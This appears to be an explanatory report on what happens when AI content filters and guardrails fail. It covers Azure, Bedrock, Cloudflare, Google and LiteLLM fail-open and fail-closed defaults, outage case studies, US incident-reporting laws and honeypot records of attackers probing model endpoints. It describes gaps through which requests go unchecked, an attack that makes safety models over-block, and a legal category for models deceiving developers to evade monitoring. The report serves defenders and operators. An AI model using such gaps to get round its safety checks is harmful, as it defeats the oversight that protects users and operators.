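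The closest public evidence comes from the Gemini classifiers, although a flag is not a ban. To choose a threshold, Kramár and colleagues treated a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on an honest request that resembles an attack. The chosen classifier flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts in the test but 6.7% of short, honest questions about cybersecurity. This weighting is a reasonable way to protect most users, but it means security professionals and students get far more than their share of the false alarms.

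### Error logs without prompts

People who favour using failures to detect attacks can reply that error logs remain available when nobody is allowed to read the prompts, because a log entry can contain just a time, an account and a response code, and none of the user's text. Amazon's logging service, CloudTrail, also kept running when thieves turned off prompt recording on Amazon Bedrock.

Such a log may be most useful for detecting stolen keys, where content monitoring is weak. If a customer's program has run for months without a validation error, an error from an unfamiliar network at three in the morning may mean that someone else is using the key. The operator can notice this without knowing anything about the customer's work.

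An operator that cannot read prompts can still monitor more than errors, because the same logs contain successful requests, network addresses and traffic volumes. Anthropic already uses metadata to find groups of fraudulent accounts. Without the prompts, the operator also loses the easiest way to check whether an alarm is false. It can ask the account's owner about the strange request, which should expose someone using a stolen account but is little use if the owner is the attacker.

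## What happens when a safety check itself stops working

If a content filter crashes, the operator loses its protection, whether an attacker or a faulty disk caused the crash. Some engineers therefore think operators should deal with broken safety checks before they search other failures for signs of an attacker. Users complain when the model times out because they get no answer, but if the filter times out, they may get an unchecked answer and have no reason to complain.

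### Refusing by default

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle behind this view, which they called "fail-safe defaults", in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A system should refuse access unless specific conditions for allowing it are met, instead of allowing access unless a rule forbids it. The two designs give the same results while the software works. A mistake in the first design tends to shut out people who should get in, and they soon report it, while a mistake in the second tends to admit people who should stay out and can last a long time because everything looks normal.

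A content filter usually lets an answer through unless a classifier flags it, so a classifier that has crashed no longer blocks anything. An operator could instead send an answer only after the classifiers have cleared it. Customers would then notice a broken filter within minutes because they would stop getting answers, though this approach has its own drawbacks.

In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998), Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham described network intrusion detectors as failing open by nature. A firewall sits in the path of the traffic, so the traffic stops if the firewall fails, but an intrusion detector only monitors traffic as it passes, so if the detector fails, the traffic continues unmonitored. They warned that this gives attackers a reason to disable the detector first.

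AI services have both types of component. Account-level monitoring is like the intrusion detector because it examines records after the user has the answer. It can't stop anything while it is down, but it can catch up later if the logs survive. A content filter that runs while the request waits is more like the firewall, and its engineers can choose what happens when it breaks.

### An unfiltered answer with a success code

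Microsoft chose to let Azure OpenAI requests complete without filtering if the content filter is down or can't finish in time. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes this behaviour to developers in a copy from October 2024. Microsoft repeated the statement in November 2025 and April 2026, so the behaviour is long-standing rather than a passing fault.

The words "in time" mean that an answer can also go out unfiltered when the filter works correctly but too slowly. Microsoft does not state the time limit or how often answers go out this way.

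The response arrives with the success code, 200. In Microsoft's example, it includes the answer's full text and gives the reason for stopping as "length", the same as for any answer that reaches its length limit. Only the "content_filter_results" field shows the problem, in an error object with the code "content_filter_error" and the message "The contents are not filtered".

Microsoft advises developers to check each response's reason for stopping, which shows whether the filter blocked something, and its error object, which shows whether the filter failed to run. A developer who checks only the reason for stopping will treat an unfiltered answer as one that passed the filter. Microsoft repeats this advice in a blog post for developers, so the problem is public, but each customer has to write the code that detects it.

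That code is easy to get slightly wrong. In the October 2024 and November 2025 copies, the part of the response that holds the error is called "content_filter_result", without the final "s". A program that looks only for this older name could miss an error stored under the newer, plural one. Microsoft may have corrected its example rather than changed the service, because the October 2024 copy already used the plural name for ordinary results.

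The absence of an error is also weak evidence that the filter ran. Microsoft's simplest example of a successful request shows a response with no filtering details, because everything passed. A program that searches such a response for an error finds none, but it would also find none if it searched under the wrong name.

Microsoft's description doesn't make clear what happens when only the input filter fails. The example's heading refers to the filter not running "on the completion", meaning the answer, and the error is attached to the answer. The explanation underneath is broad enough that it could also cover the prompt. A developer who needs to know would have to ask Microsoft or test it.

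The troubleshooting section of Microsoft's June 2026 guardrails overview covers guardrails that don't apply, flag too much or miss tool calls, but not guardrails that are down. The April 2026 statement is therefore the most recent public description of what happens in an outage.

### Safety checks that work but leave gaps

An operator can also lose protection while every component is working, and Microsoft's June 2026 overview describes how this can happen with agents. Microsoft's guardrails can inspect an agent's work at four points: the user's message, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final answer. The two tool checks were still in preview, meaning Microsoft had released them for testing.

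If an operator gives an agent its own guardrail, that guardrail completely replaces the one on the underlying model. Suppose the airline from the earlier example has a model with a strict filter for violent content. The airline then builds a booking agent whose guardrail checks for violence in the user's message and the final answer, but not in tool calls. Nothing will scan what the agent sends to the booking system or what comes back. The log will contain no errors, because no component has failed.

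Some guardrail controls run only on models and have no effect on agents. An operator can still assign a guardrail containing these controls to an agent. Because the controls appear in the list of settings, the operator could reasonably believe they were active.

A smaller problem is that two labels in the overview's table of severity levels appear to be the wrong way round. Microsoft labels the "Low" setting "least restrictive" and the "High" setting "most restrictive", but "Low" flags everything from low severity upwards, while "High" flags only the most severe content. In November 2025, Microsoft described the setting that filters low, medium and high severity as the strictest. An operator who trusted the newer labels could choose the weakest filter while trying to choose the strongest.

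A filter's judgements can change as well. Early in 2026, jaehyung1.lee (2026), who was responsible for a live service on Azure, reported on Microsoft's support forum that the filter had begun to treat some content as low-risk. The customer could not tell whether the filter had become more accurate, become less sensitive or developed a temporary fault, and asked whether there was a history of changes. An error log could not have answered the question, because the filter ran every time and returned a valid result.

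The table lists these gaps with the evidence each one leaves.

| Gap | What the user sees | What the operator can look for |
|---|---|---|
| The filter is down or too slow | A normal answer | An error object inside a successful response |
| Nobody attached a guardrail to the request | A normal answer | A missing guardrail identifier |
| The agent's guardrail doesn't cover tool calls | A normal answer | The gap in the guardrail's settings |
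| The filter has become more lenient | An answer where there used to be a block | A change in the severity ratings for similar content |

Only the first of the four is a failure in the sense used in this subject. People who prioritize broken checks would probably want operators to deal with all four, since a harmful request gets through in each case. But the other three are problems of configuration and accuracy, which an operator won't find by studying errors.

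### Cloudflare's notice of October 27, 2026

Microsoft documents what its filter will do if it breaks. Cloudflare has publicly reported an actual fault in AI Security for Apps, a product it sells to companies that want to screen the use of their AI applications. At 16:31 UTC on October 27, 2026, Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) announced an investigation into "intermittent failures in unsafe topic detection". Three minutes later, Cloudflare said it had identified the problem and was working on a fix.

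These two updates show that a commercial safety check at times stopped working properly. They don't give the cause, the number of customers affected or when the fault began, which may have been before the first notice. They also leave out what happened to prompts during the failures, which customers would most need to know.

The effect would depend on how each customer used the detector. When it returned nothing, a company that blocked only flagged prompts would have let prompts through, while one that required a clear result first would have turned them away. A broken check can also err towards blocking. In the Cloudflare outage of November 2025, the older proxy gave bot scores of zero, which would have shut out real visitors.

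Intermittent faults are harder to notice than complete ones. A tester who sends a forbidden prompt to a filter that is completely down will discover the fault at once, but if the filter fails on only one request in twenty, the same test will pass 95% of the time.

### Accidents, demonstrations and attacks

Three kinds of evidence bear on how dangerous a failed check is, and there are very different amounts of each.

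The evidence that safety checks sometimes fail by accident is good, but there is little of it. Cloudflare's notice records one such failure, and Microsoft's error message for filters that didn't run strongly suggests that this happens. Neither company has published a count, and public sources don't allow even a rough estimate of what share of the world's AI requests go out unchecked.

Researchers have also deliberately made some kinds of security check fail, in tests rather than on services with real victims. These tests show that the system tested has a weakness, but not whether criminals know about it or would find it worth the effort to exploit.

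There appears to be no confirmed public case of an attacker making an AI service's safety check fail and then exploiting the gap. The closest events are the thefts that Sysdig described, in which some intruders turned off prompt logging on Amazon Bedrock. They wanted less oversight, as Ptacek and Newsham would have predicted. But they used a stolen account's permissions to change a setting rather than breaking a check, and prompt logging can't block anything.

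This lack of cases is only weak evidence that attackers do not exploit filter outages. If an attacker got through during an outage, the response would be marked as successful, and a victim who never checked for the error object would not know there was anything to report. But attackers may also not have tried, since many can get what they want by rewording a prompt, and waiting for a filter to break may seem slower.

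How much harm a gap does depends partly on whether an accident or an attack caused it. An accidental outage lets through whatever requests happen to arrive, and most of those are innocent. Suppose an AI service handles a million requests a day, spread evenly, and its filter normally blocks 0.5% of them. If the filter is down for an hour, about 41,700 requests go through unchecked, including about 208 that it would have blocked. The model would still refuse some of those because its training doesn't depend on the filter.

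An attacker who could cause or recognise the outage would choose which requests went through, so the 0.5% would no longer apply. A short outage could then matter more than a long accidental one. This is the main reason to worry about failing open even briefly, but it assumes an ability that nobody has publicly caught an attacker using.

Operators have reason to fix broken checks first whether or not failures are good evidence of attacks. Using a failure as evidence requires judging the motive behind it, and when attackers are rare, most of the users flagged this way can be innocent even if the judgments are usually right. An alarm that reports "the filter did not run on this answer" is correct whenever the record is correct, and the operator can act on it without accusing anyone.

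### How operators can find unchecked requests

The hypothetical outage would be hard to see on a chart of blocked requests. The filter would normally block 5,000 requests a day, and on the day of the outage it would block about 4,790, a 4% drop that could easily be chance. On a chart of error objects, the outage would appear as a jump from almost nothing to 41,700 in one hour.

In addition to its rules on Bedrock errors, Elastic publishes a rule for finding requests that no guardrail checked. *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* (2024) searches the log of prompts and answers for calls with no guardrail identifier and raises an alert when a user has made more than five. Its risk score is 47, or medium, the same as for Elastic's rule on guardrail violations.

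Elastic says that a user who calls a model without a guardrail may be deliberately avoiding it to reach sensitive information or exploit a weakness. The one innocent explanation it gives is that someone is testing a new model or policy without guardrails. A developer who forgot to attach a guardrail would trigger the same alert. That alert would be a false positive for anyone looking for attackers, but useful to an operator who wants every request checked.

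The March 2025 version of the rule is more sensitive than its description suggests. Elastic describes it as counting calls within one minute by the same user in the same account. The search calculates the minute of each call but then counts by user alone, so six calls by one user spread over the whole search period would trigger it.

The rule finds requests that never had a guardrail, the second row of the table above. If a request had a guardrail that crashed, the log would presumably still contain the identifier, so the rule would miss the failure. An operator on Bedrock would also need to monitor the guardrail's own server errors, which AWS counts separately.

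Azure offers a more direct sign that the filter ran. Operators can turn on annotations, which Microsoft describes as details of the filter's results for each request. For each main category of harmful content, the annotations give the severity and whether the filter blocked the content. Operators can get them even for severity levels they have chosen not to block.

With annotations on, the operator can apply Saltzer and Schroeder's principle to the log by counting an answer as checked only if the check's results are there, rather than whenever no error appears. A misspelt name in the monitoring software would then make every answer look unchecked, and somebody would fix it the same day.

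An operator that sends a user identifier with each call, as Microsoft recommends, can also see whether the unchecked answers from an hour of missing filter results went to everyone or mostly to one person. If they went mostly to one person, that would be a reason to read that person's prompts, though an honest customer who sends many requests could produce the same pattern.

None of this stops the answer from reaching the user if the service has already sent it. The customer's software can still check for the error object before displaying a response that arrives all at once, but the user may have read most of a streamed response by the time the error object arrives.

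### Whether a company has to report a lapse

Two American state laws require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but in most cases a failed safety filter doesn't count as one.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which are those that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines four kinds:

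- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

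"Catastrophic risk" here means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

If a filter crashes for an hour and no harm follows, the developer has nothing to report. The developer also seems to have nothing to report if someone uses the outage to get dangerous advice about a weapon but has not yet hurt anybody, because the second kind of incident requires harm. If the advice contributed to an attack that killed more than 50 people, the developer would have to report the harm, and the broken filter would be part of the explanation. A model that tricked its developer into switching off a filter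 could fall under the fourth kind even if nobody was hurt, but an ordinary timeout would not, because it involves no deception.

A lapse could still break the law in another way. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks, including the protections they apply. If a company promised in its framework that a filter would screen every request about biology, an outage that let such requests through might breach that promise. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't require the company to report the breach.

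New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final wording comes from the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, which uses the same four kinds of incident as California's law and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. A filter outage is therefore no more reportable in New York than in California. The two laws differ mainly in their deadlines and penalties.

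| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Deadline if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| First annual summary of incidents | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |

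An earlier version of the New York law might have covered more. According to the law firm Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025), the bill that lawmakers first passed required developers to report any "safety incident", including one that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had happened. A developer whose filter failed while someone was asking for help with a bioweapon would have had to seriously consider whether the failure met that definition.

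That wording was dropped during negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with that of California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, compromised by adopting much of the California law.

New York could widen the duty again. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) write in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act gives a new state office the power to make rules. Under the New York State Legislature's text, the office may consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could conceivably ask developers about failed safety checks, although the act's examples concern information after a critical incident and the sharing of safety frameworks.

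Both laws also leave out many of the companies whose checks might fail. Neither law requires reports from an airline that rents a model for its chatbot or a company that only sells filters, because these companies don't train frontier models.

Even the incidents that developers report will stay largely private. Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws, and the annual summaries will contain only anonymised, combined information. Researchers who want to know how often safety checks fail open, or whether attackers exploit those failures, will have to rely on what companies choose to publish.

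## Whether to block or allow requests when a safety check fails

While a filter is broken, the operator can allow requests (fail open) to keep the service running or block them (fail closed) to keep unchecked answers from reaching users. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between security and reliability. Even engineers who agree that broken checks need urgent repair disagree about which to choose, largely because they make different assumptions about whether an attacker can influence when a filter fails.

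### Outages that began in a check

People who favour failing open usually cite outages in which a check did more damage than the thing it was checking for. Such an outage hit much of Google Cloud on June 12, 2025. Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, traces the outage to Service Control, a program that checks whether each API request is authorised and within its quota.

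On May 29, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. The new code could not handle policies with blank fields, but none existed yet, so nobody noticed the flaw. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy with blank fields entered the system and spread around the world within seconds. Service Control then crashed repeatedly in every region and could not approve requests, so customers got 503 errors.

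Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty check within 40. In one large region, the restarting programs overloaded a database they all relied on, and recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Ventrata had trouble taking online orders and payments in the meantime. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) lists Gmail and the API for Google's Gemini models among the many affected products.

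Google promised to split Service Control into separate parts and make it fail open, so that it can keep serving requests if one check fails. Engineers had already done something similar by hand when they bypassed the quota check, after which most regions recovered.

A quota check is relatively safe to skip, however. If it fails open for an hour, some customers may use more than their share and Google can bill them later, but nobody can take back a dangerous answer. Service Control also handles authorisation, and Google did not specify which of these checks would fail open. The outage is good evidence against letting a minor check stop a whole service, but weaker evidence that content filters should fail open.

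Cloudflare drew a similar lesson from two outages. In November 2025, an oversized file crashed its bot detection. A second outage, on December 5, involved no attacker. It lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for roughly 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers were strengthening the company's firewall against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and switched off an internal testing tool they didn't need at the time. This triggered a bug that had been in the older proxy for years, and the proxy began returning 500 errors.

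Cloudflare announced the same day that it would replace "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" in its critical components. If a configuration file was corrupt, the system would log the error and either return to settings known to work or let traffic pass without a bot score. Two weeks later, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concluded by the same reasoning that the failed bot detector in the November outage should not have stopped traffic by default.

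Cloudflare also found that its own access controls had slowed the repairs in both outages by keeping staff away from tools they needed. In November, a bot check on the login page stopped working, so many customers could not log in to change their settings. A check that fails closed can therefore lock out the people trying to fix the problem. By May 2026, Cloudflare had set up backup ways for staff to get into 18 key services and had practised using them with more than 200 people.

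The remaining argument for failing open is that a filter may fail far more often than anyone sends a harmful request. Nearly everyone turned away during a failure would then be an honest user, and some of those users may depend on the service for their work.

### When one missed request is too many

Supporters of failing closed reply that some answers are dangerous enough to justify turning away many honest users. Most of those users can try again in ten minutes, but the operator can't take back an unchecked answer that helps someone make a biological weapon.

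LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API* explains how to connect an outside filter to the LiteLLM gateway. If the filter returns an error, the gateway blocks requests by default because, LiteLLM explains, a guardrail is usually a security control. LiteLLM warns that allowing requests through instead is a "complete bypass on failure", and recommends this setting only to operators who need availability more than security.

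Cloudflare's December outage can also support this side. The bug appeared while the proxy was processing firewall rules, and Cloudflare was rushing to protect customers from attackers who wanted to exploit the React flaw. If the proxy had skipped the rules and let the traffic through, the websites would have stayed up for those 25 minutes, but with less protection from attackers.

People who favor blocking requests when a check fails and people who favor allowing them are often thinking of different checks. Letting a few bots onto a shopping site or an insult through a profanity filter does little harm. An operator with several filters can block requests when some of them fail and allow requests when others do.

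### Ten million requests a day

Suppose an AI service handles 10,000,000 requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its filter fails on 0.1% of all requests. The filter would fail about 10,000 times a day, and the service would have to either block or allow each of those requests.

If the failures are random, the filter also fails on 0.1% of the harmful requests, so failing open lets about one harmful request a day go unchecked. Failing closed blocks that request, but also about 10,000 others. Many operators would accept the one unchecked request, especially since the model itself might refuse it.

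Now suppose attackers can make the filter fail on half of their requests. Failing open lets 500 harmful requests a day through unchecked, while failing closed still blocks about 10,000 harmless ones.

| | Harmful requests unchecked if the filter fails open | Harmless requests turned away if it fails closed | Harmless requests turned away for each harmful one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are random | 1 | About 10,000 | About 10,000 |
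| Attackers cause failures on half their requests | 500 | About 10,000 | About 20 |

The same comparison works for any service. Failing open is the cheaper choice when

M × b × p < T × (1 − b) × q

M is the harm from missing one harmful request, T is the harm from turning away one harmless request, and b is the share of all requests that are harmful. The filter fails on a share p of harmful requests and a share q of harmless ones.

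If failures are random, p and q are equal and cancel out. The operator should then fail open unless missing one harmful request is at least 9,999 times as bad as turning away one harmless request. The filter's failure rate doesn't affect this threshold, because more failures increase the harm from failing open and from failing closed by the same factor. Supporters of failing open are therefore right that most of the people turned away are honest, but this is because harmful requests are rare, and it would be true even if the filter hardly ever failed.

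If attackers can cause failures on half their requests, the threshold drops from 9,999 to about 20. An operator could reasonably consider one missed request for help with fraud worse than 20 error messages, so even moderate harms would then justify failing closed. For a filter that screens for help with biological weapons, failing closed may be right even at the higher threshold.

The operator may not know which situation it is in. In the example, the attackers' 500 failures raise the overall failure rate only from 0.1% to about 0.105%, which nobody would notice on a chart.

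The figure of one half is invented, and there seems to be no public estimate of how much attackers can influence any commercial filter's failures. Such an estimate matters because the dispute depends on whether failures are independent of what the user intends.

### A filter that failed on particular requests

An outage of Google's Gemini models on February 27, 2026 shows that a filter's failures can depend on what people send. Google Cloud (2026) attributes the outage to a configuration change in the safety filtering service that supports all Gemini models. The change caused problems only with "some specific requests", but these reduced the capacity of the whole filtering service. Customers got errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes, until engineers reversed the change and added capacity.

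Google does not describe the requests or who sent them, and nothing in its report suggests an attack. The requests did no damage until Google made a faulty change. But the failures began with particular requests, not at random, and then spread to everyone else's. An attacker who happened to send such a request would have affected the filter in a way that most users did not.

Customers got errors instead of unfiltered answers, so to them the system appeared to fail closed, although Google doesn't describe it that way. Pay-as-you-go customers mostly got a 429, the usual rate-limit code, while those with reserved capacity got a 503. An analyst who removed rate-limit errors from the log would have lost much of the evidence that a safety check had broken.

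### Blocking as a way to deny service

The Gemini outage also illustrates the main objection to failing closed. If requests can't go through without the filter, anyone who can break the filter can stop the service for everyone. The attacker gets no unchecked answers, but may not need them if the goal is to harm the operator or its customers.

Operators can limit the damage by running separate copies of their software for different groups of customers. Cloudflare now does this with some of its software, so that a faulty update reaches only some customers. An AI company could contain an attack in much the same way by running separate copies of its filter.

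An attacker can also deny service without breaking the filter, by making it block harmless requests. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) tests this on several safety models. It assumes that the attacker can secretly add a short piece of text to everything the victim sends, and searches for text that seems harmless to a person but makes the safety model treat the whole request as unsafe.

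At its most effective, when the attacker knew the model's internal details, the attack made Llama Guard 3, an open safety model, block more than 97% of harmless requests. The original Llama Guard was harder to attack than this later version. The attack made GPT-4o, whose internal details are secret, block fewer than 16%. Zhang and colleagues also corrupted models through their training data, which worked much better on the older GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4o.

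Two existing defences reduced the attack's success but made the filter much less accurate. With either one in place, the filter caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones.

The attack is hard to start because the attacker must already be able to change the victim's prompts or the model's training. Someone with that much access could instead shut down the victim's software, but Zhang and colleagues argue that false blocks would be harder to notice and could do serious damage in finance or healthcare. They advise users who see many failed requests to inspect their own systems by hand, so they too treat a rise in errors as a possible sign of attack.

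The 2025 survey lists this attack among the threats to language models as a research finding, and there appears to be no public case of anyone using it on a live service. The attack is also a poor argument for failing open, because the filter is still working and returns a valid but mistaken decision, which a gateway set to fail open would still enforce. The results are a reason to test how easily a filter blocks innocent requests, whatever the operator decides about outages.

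### Retrying the check

An operator can rerun a failed check before deciding whether to block or allow the request, and this works very well for random failures. In the invented service, if the filter failed independently on 0.1% of first attempts and 0.1% of retries, failing closed after one retry would turn away about 10 honest requests a day instead of 10,000. That would remove most of the argument for failing open.

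Real failures are seldom that independent. If the filter is down for an hour, retries during that hour will also fail. A request whose content breaks the filter will probably break it again, which is one reason to block it (fail closed) if the last retry fails.

LiteLLM can retry a failed safety check, but this is off by default. An operator can allow up to five retries, and each gets the full time limit again, so a filter with a five-second limit could delay a request by 30 seconds. The gateway retries only if the check timed out or lost its connection after reaching the filter. It does not retry when the filter refuses the connection, returns an error code, or blocks the request. If every attempt fails, the gateway blocks or allows the request according to the operator's original setting.

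### Holding the answer or checking it later

An operator can also hold an answer until the output filter has checked it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes this as the default for streamed answers on Amazon Bedrock. The guardrail collects one or more pieces of the answer and scans them before the user sees them, which adds some delay. AWS also offers an asynchronous mode that avoids this delay.

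Developers put Cloudflare's AI Gateway in front of models from other companies, and how they connect to it determines whether its filter can block an answer. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, if requests go through the gateway's own address, the gateway sends an answer only after the filter has checked all of it, so the text doesn't stream. If they go through Cloudflare's general API, the answer streams immediately, and the filter checks it and records the result but cannot stop it. The filter checks the prompt beforehand in both cases. A check typically adds about half a second.

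Filtering answers after delivery helps the operator find accounts to investigate, and a slow or broken filter does not delay anyone. However, the check comes too late if an answer is dangerous as soon as someone reads it. Holding the answer until the check finishes avoids that problem, but the operator still needs a rule for when the check never finishes. If the rule is to block, the operator has also spent compute generating an answer that nobody will see.

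### Backup filters and restricted service

A simpler backup filter could take over when the main one fails. A list of forbidden phrases, for example, would miss a lot but rarely crash. LiteLLM and Cloudflare don't describe this kind of automatic switch in their manuals.

Gemini has built-in safety filters, and Google sells a separate filter called Model Armor that companies can add. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that if a company turns on Model Armor for a whole project and also configures the built-in filters, both run and the stricter result applies. If Model Armor failed, the built-in filters would presumably still check the request. But if the company attaches Model Armor settings to a single request, Google ignores the built-in filters for that request. Google doesn't explain whether they turn back on if Model Armor fails, so a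 company that chooses this more precise option could lose its backup.

An operator can also fall back on an older version of the same filter. Cloudflare adopted this approach for its network after the 2025 outages and calls it "fail stale". If its software can't read a new configuration, it keeps using the last one that worked. If that one is missing, the software fails open or closed. Cloudflare chose between the two separately for each kind of failure, depending on whether a reduced service would be better than none. Bot detection, for example, fails open. The overall policy is more cautious than the "fail-open" error handling Cloudflare announced on the day of the December outage. Falling back on an older version works after a bad update like the one in November, but not when the filter's machines are overloaded.

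An operator could also keep the service running in a restricted mode. While its filter is down, the airline's chatbot might answer questions about baggage but refuse to change a booking. None of these vendors documents a built-in restricted mode, though LiteLLM lets operators choose for each filter whether to block or allow requests when it fails. An operator could block requests when a weapons filter fails but allow them when a profanity filter does.

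Cloudflare's AI Gateway is less flexible. Operators can set each category of harm to "block" or "flag", but if the filter does not respond, the gateway blocks the whole request when even one category is set to "block". The request goes ahead if the operator has only set categories to "flag". An operator who blocks content about weapons and only flags defamation would therefore turn away every user in an outage, including someone asking for a recipe.

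### What products do by default

Defaults matter because many operators never change them, and vendors have chosen opposite ones. LangWatch's *Guardrails*, the manual for another gateway, lists the choice between blocking and allowing as one of the three parts of every guardrail, which makes it hard to overlook. Elsewhere, the choice can depend on a setting that few people would think to look for.

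OpenAI's *Quickstart*, a guide to the company's free library of guardrails, describes a default called "Fail-Safe Mode", in which a request continues if a guardrail can't run. This is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe defaults". Developers who want errors to stop the request must choose "Fail-Secure Mode". OpenAI gives a wrong model name as an example of something that could stop a guardrail from running. In the default mode, the library then reports that the guardrail was not triggered, just as it would for a harmless request, so a misspelled model name could leave a guardrail off for months.

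According to Cisco's *Fail modes*, DefenseClaw, the company's security software for AI agents, has one setting for when the gateway returns an unusable response and another for when the gateway is unreachable. Both fail open by default. An operator who changed only the first setting might think the system now failed closed, but it would still let requests through if the gateway went down.

The default also includes a time limit on the check. When MuleSoft's gateway uses Amazon's guardrails, it waits five seconds for them before it rejects the request. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* gives a limit of ten seconds for a filter from the security company Palo Alto Networks, and LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* gives 30 seconds for one from Gray Swan, another security company. Gray Swan's filter then fails open, so a user could wait 30 seconds and still get an unchecked answer.

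| Product | Default when the check fails | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, general setting for outside filters | Block | Allow after any error, or only if the filter is unreachable |
| LiteLLM with Palo Alto Networks | Block | Allow, except after configuration errors |
| LiteLLM with Gray Swan | Allow | Block |
| MuleSoft with Amazon's guardrails | Block | Allow |
| LangWatch | Block | Allow |
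| OpenAI's guardrails library | Allow | Stop with an error |
| Google's Model Armor with Gemini | Allow | No setting described |
| Cisco DefenseClaw | Allow | Block, with separate settings for different failures |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | Block if any category is set to "block", otherwise allow | The setting for each category |

Microsoft documents that Azure OpenAI also allows requests by default. The AI developers in this group, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, all let requests continue in the products they describe, while most of the independent gateways block them. This is possibly because a large developer gets blamed for every outage, whereas a company that installs a separate security gateway has already decided to accept some inconvenience. The vendors don't give this explanation, and Google's Gemini outage shows that a broken built-in filter can still stop a developer's service.

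Google warns that the service skips the check when Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in a region, which can "occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses". Missing permissions and exceeded quotas still produce errors if the operator has set Model Armor to block.

LiteLLM's three rows show how easily an operator could accidentally change how it handles failed checks. A company that replaced Palo Alto's filter with Gray Swan's and kept the default settings would go from blocking requests during an outage to allowing them. LiteLLM would log each failed check, but users would see only normal answers.

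## Whether attackers can probe without causing failures

Studying failures can reveal only the attackers who cause them. Recordings from decoy servers show that much of the probing aimed at AI systems consists of ordinary requests that a healthy server would answer. Some probing does depend on errors, because the error is the information the attacker wants. How many errors an attacker causes seems to depend mostly on how much they already know about the system.

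### Harmless questions sent to decoy servers

Security companies study probing with honeypots, which are decoy systems that record what attackers do. GreyNoise, which tracks internet scanning, runs honeypots that imitate servers running Ollama, the program many organisations use to host their own models. Its *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* (2026) reports 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026.

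Most of the sessions belonged to one campaign. Starting on December 28, it used two IP addresses to open 80,469 sessions in eleven days and try more than 73 model endpoints, the addresses at which software can reach a model. The requests were for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several other developers. GreyNoise thinks the people behind the campaign were looking for misconfigured proxy servers that would pass a stranger's requests on to a commercial model.

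The sender's most common prompt was "hi", sent 32,716 times. The sender asked how many states there are in the United States 27,778 times, and another 17,979 times asked this along with questions about the date and the model's name. There were also 8,073 empty prompts and 2,024 that asked how often the letter r appears in "strawberry". No content filter would have a reason to block any of these prompts. GreyNoise believes the sender chose harmless questions to identify the model without triggering alerts, though a short question is also the simplest way to find out whether a server answers.

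GreyNoise attributes the campaign to a professional attacker because both addresses had previously exploited known software flaws, more than 200 in all. It is less worried about a smaller campaign in the same data, which tried to make servers connect to outside addresses and probably came from researchers or people seeking bug rewards. Bob Rudis, GreyNoise's vice president of data science, wrote up the findings, according to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026). A security newsletter, *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* (2026), adds that another company, Defused, had reported similar requests to its own honeypots a day earlier, so the campaign was not limited to GreyNoise's network.

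Zenity Labs, the research team of another security company, ran honeypots from February 22 to June 3, 2026. The honeypots imitated Ollama, the LiteLLM gateway and two other programs for running models and agents.

| What visitors did | Requests | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a greeting or asked for the software version | About 60,000 | 235 |
| Read the catalogue of available models | About 31,000 | About 1,000 |
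| Asked the model to identify itself | 446 | 57 |

Two addresses sent much of this traffic. One sent "Hi" 2,619 times to each of eight models, and the other sent "hello" about 23,000 times across 31 models. Zenity probably counted both among the greetings, in which case these two addresses sent nearly three-quarters of them. The number of requests is therefore a poor guide to the number of attackers. Zenity accepts that some visitors may have been researchers, but other security services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses as suspicious or malicious.

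### What quiet probing leaves in the log

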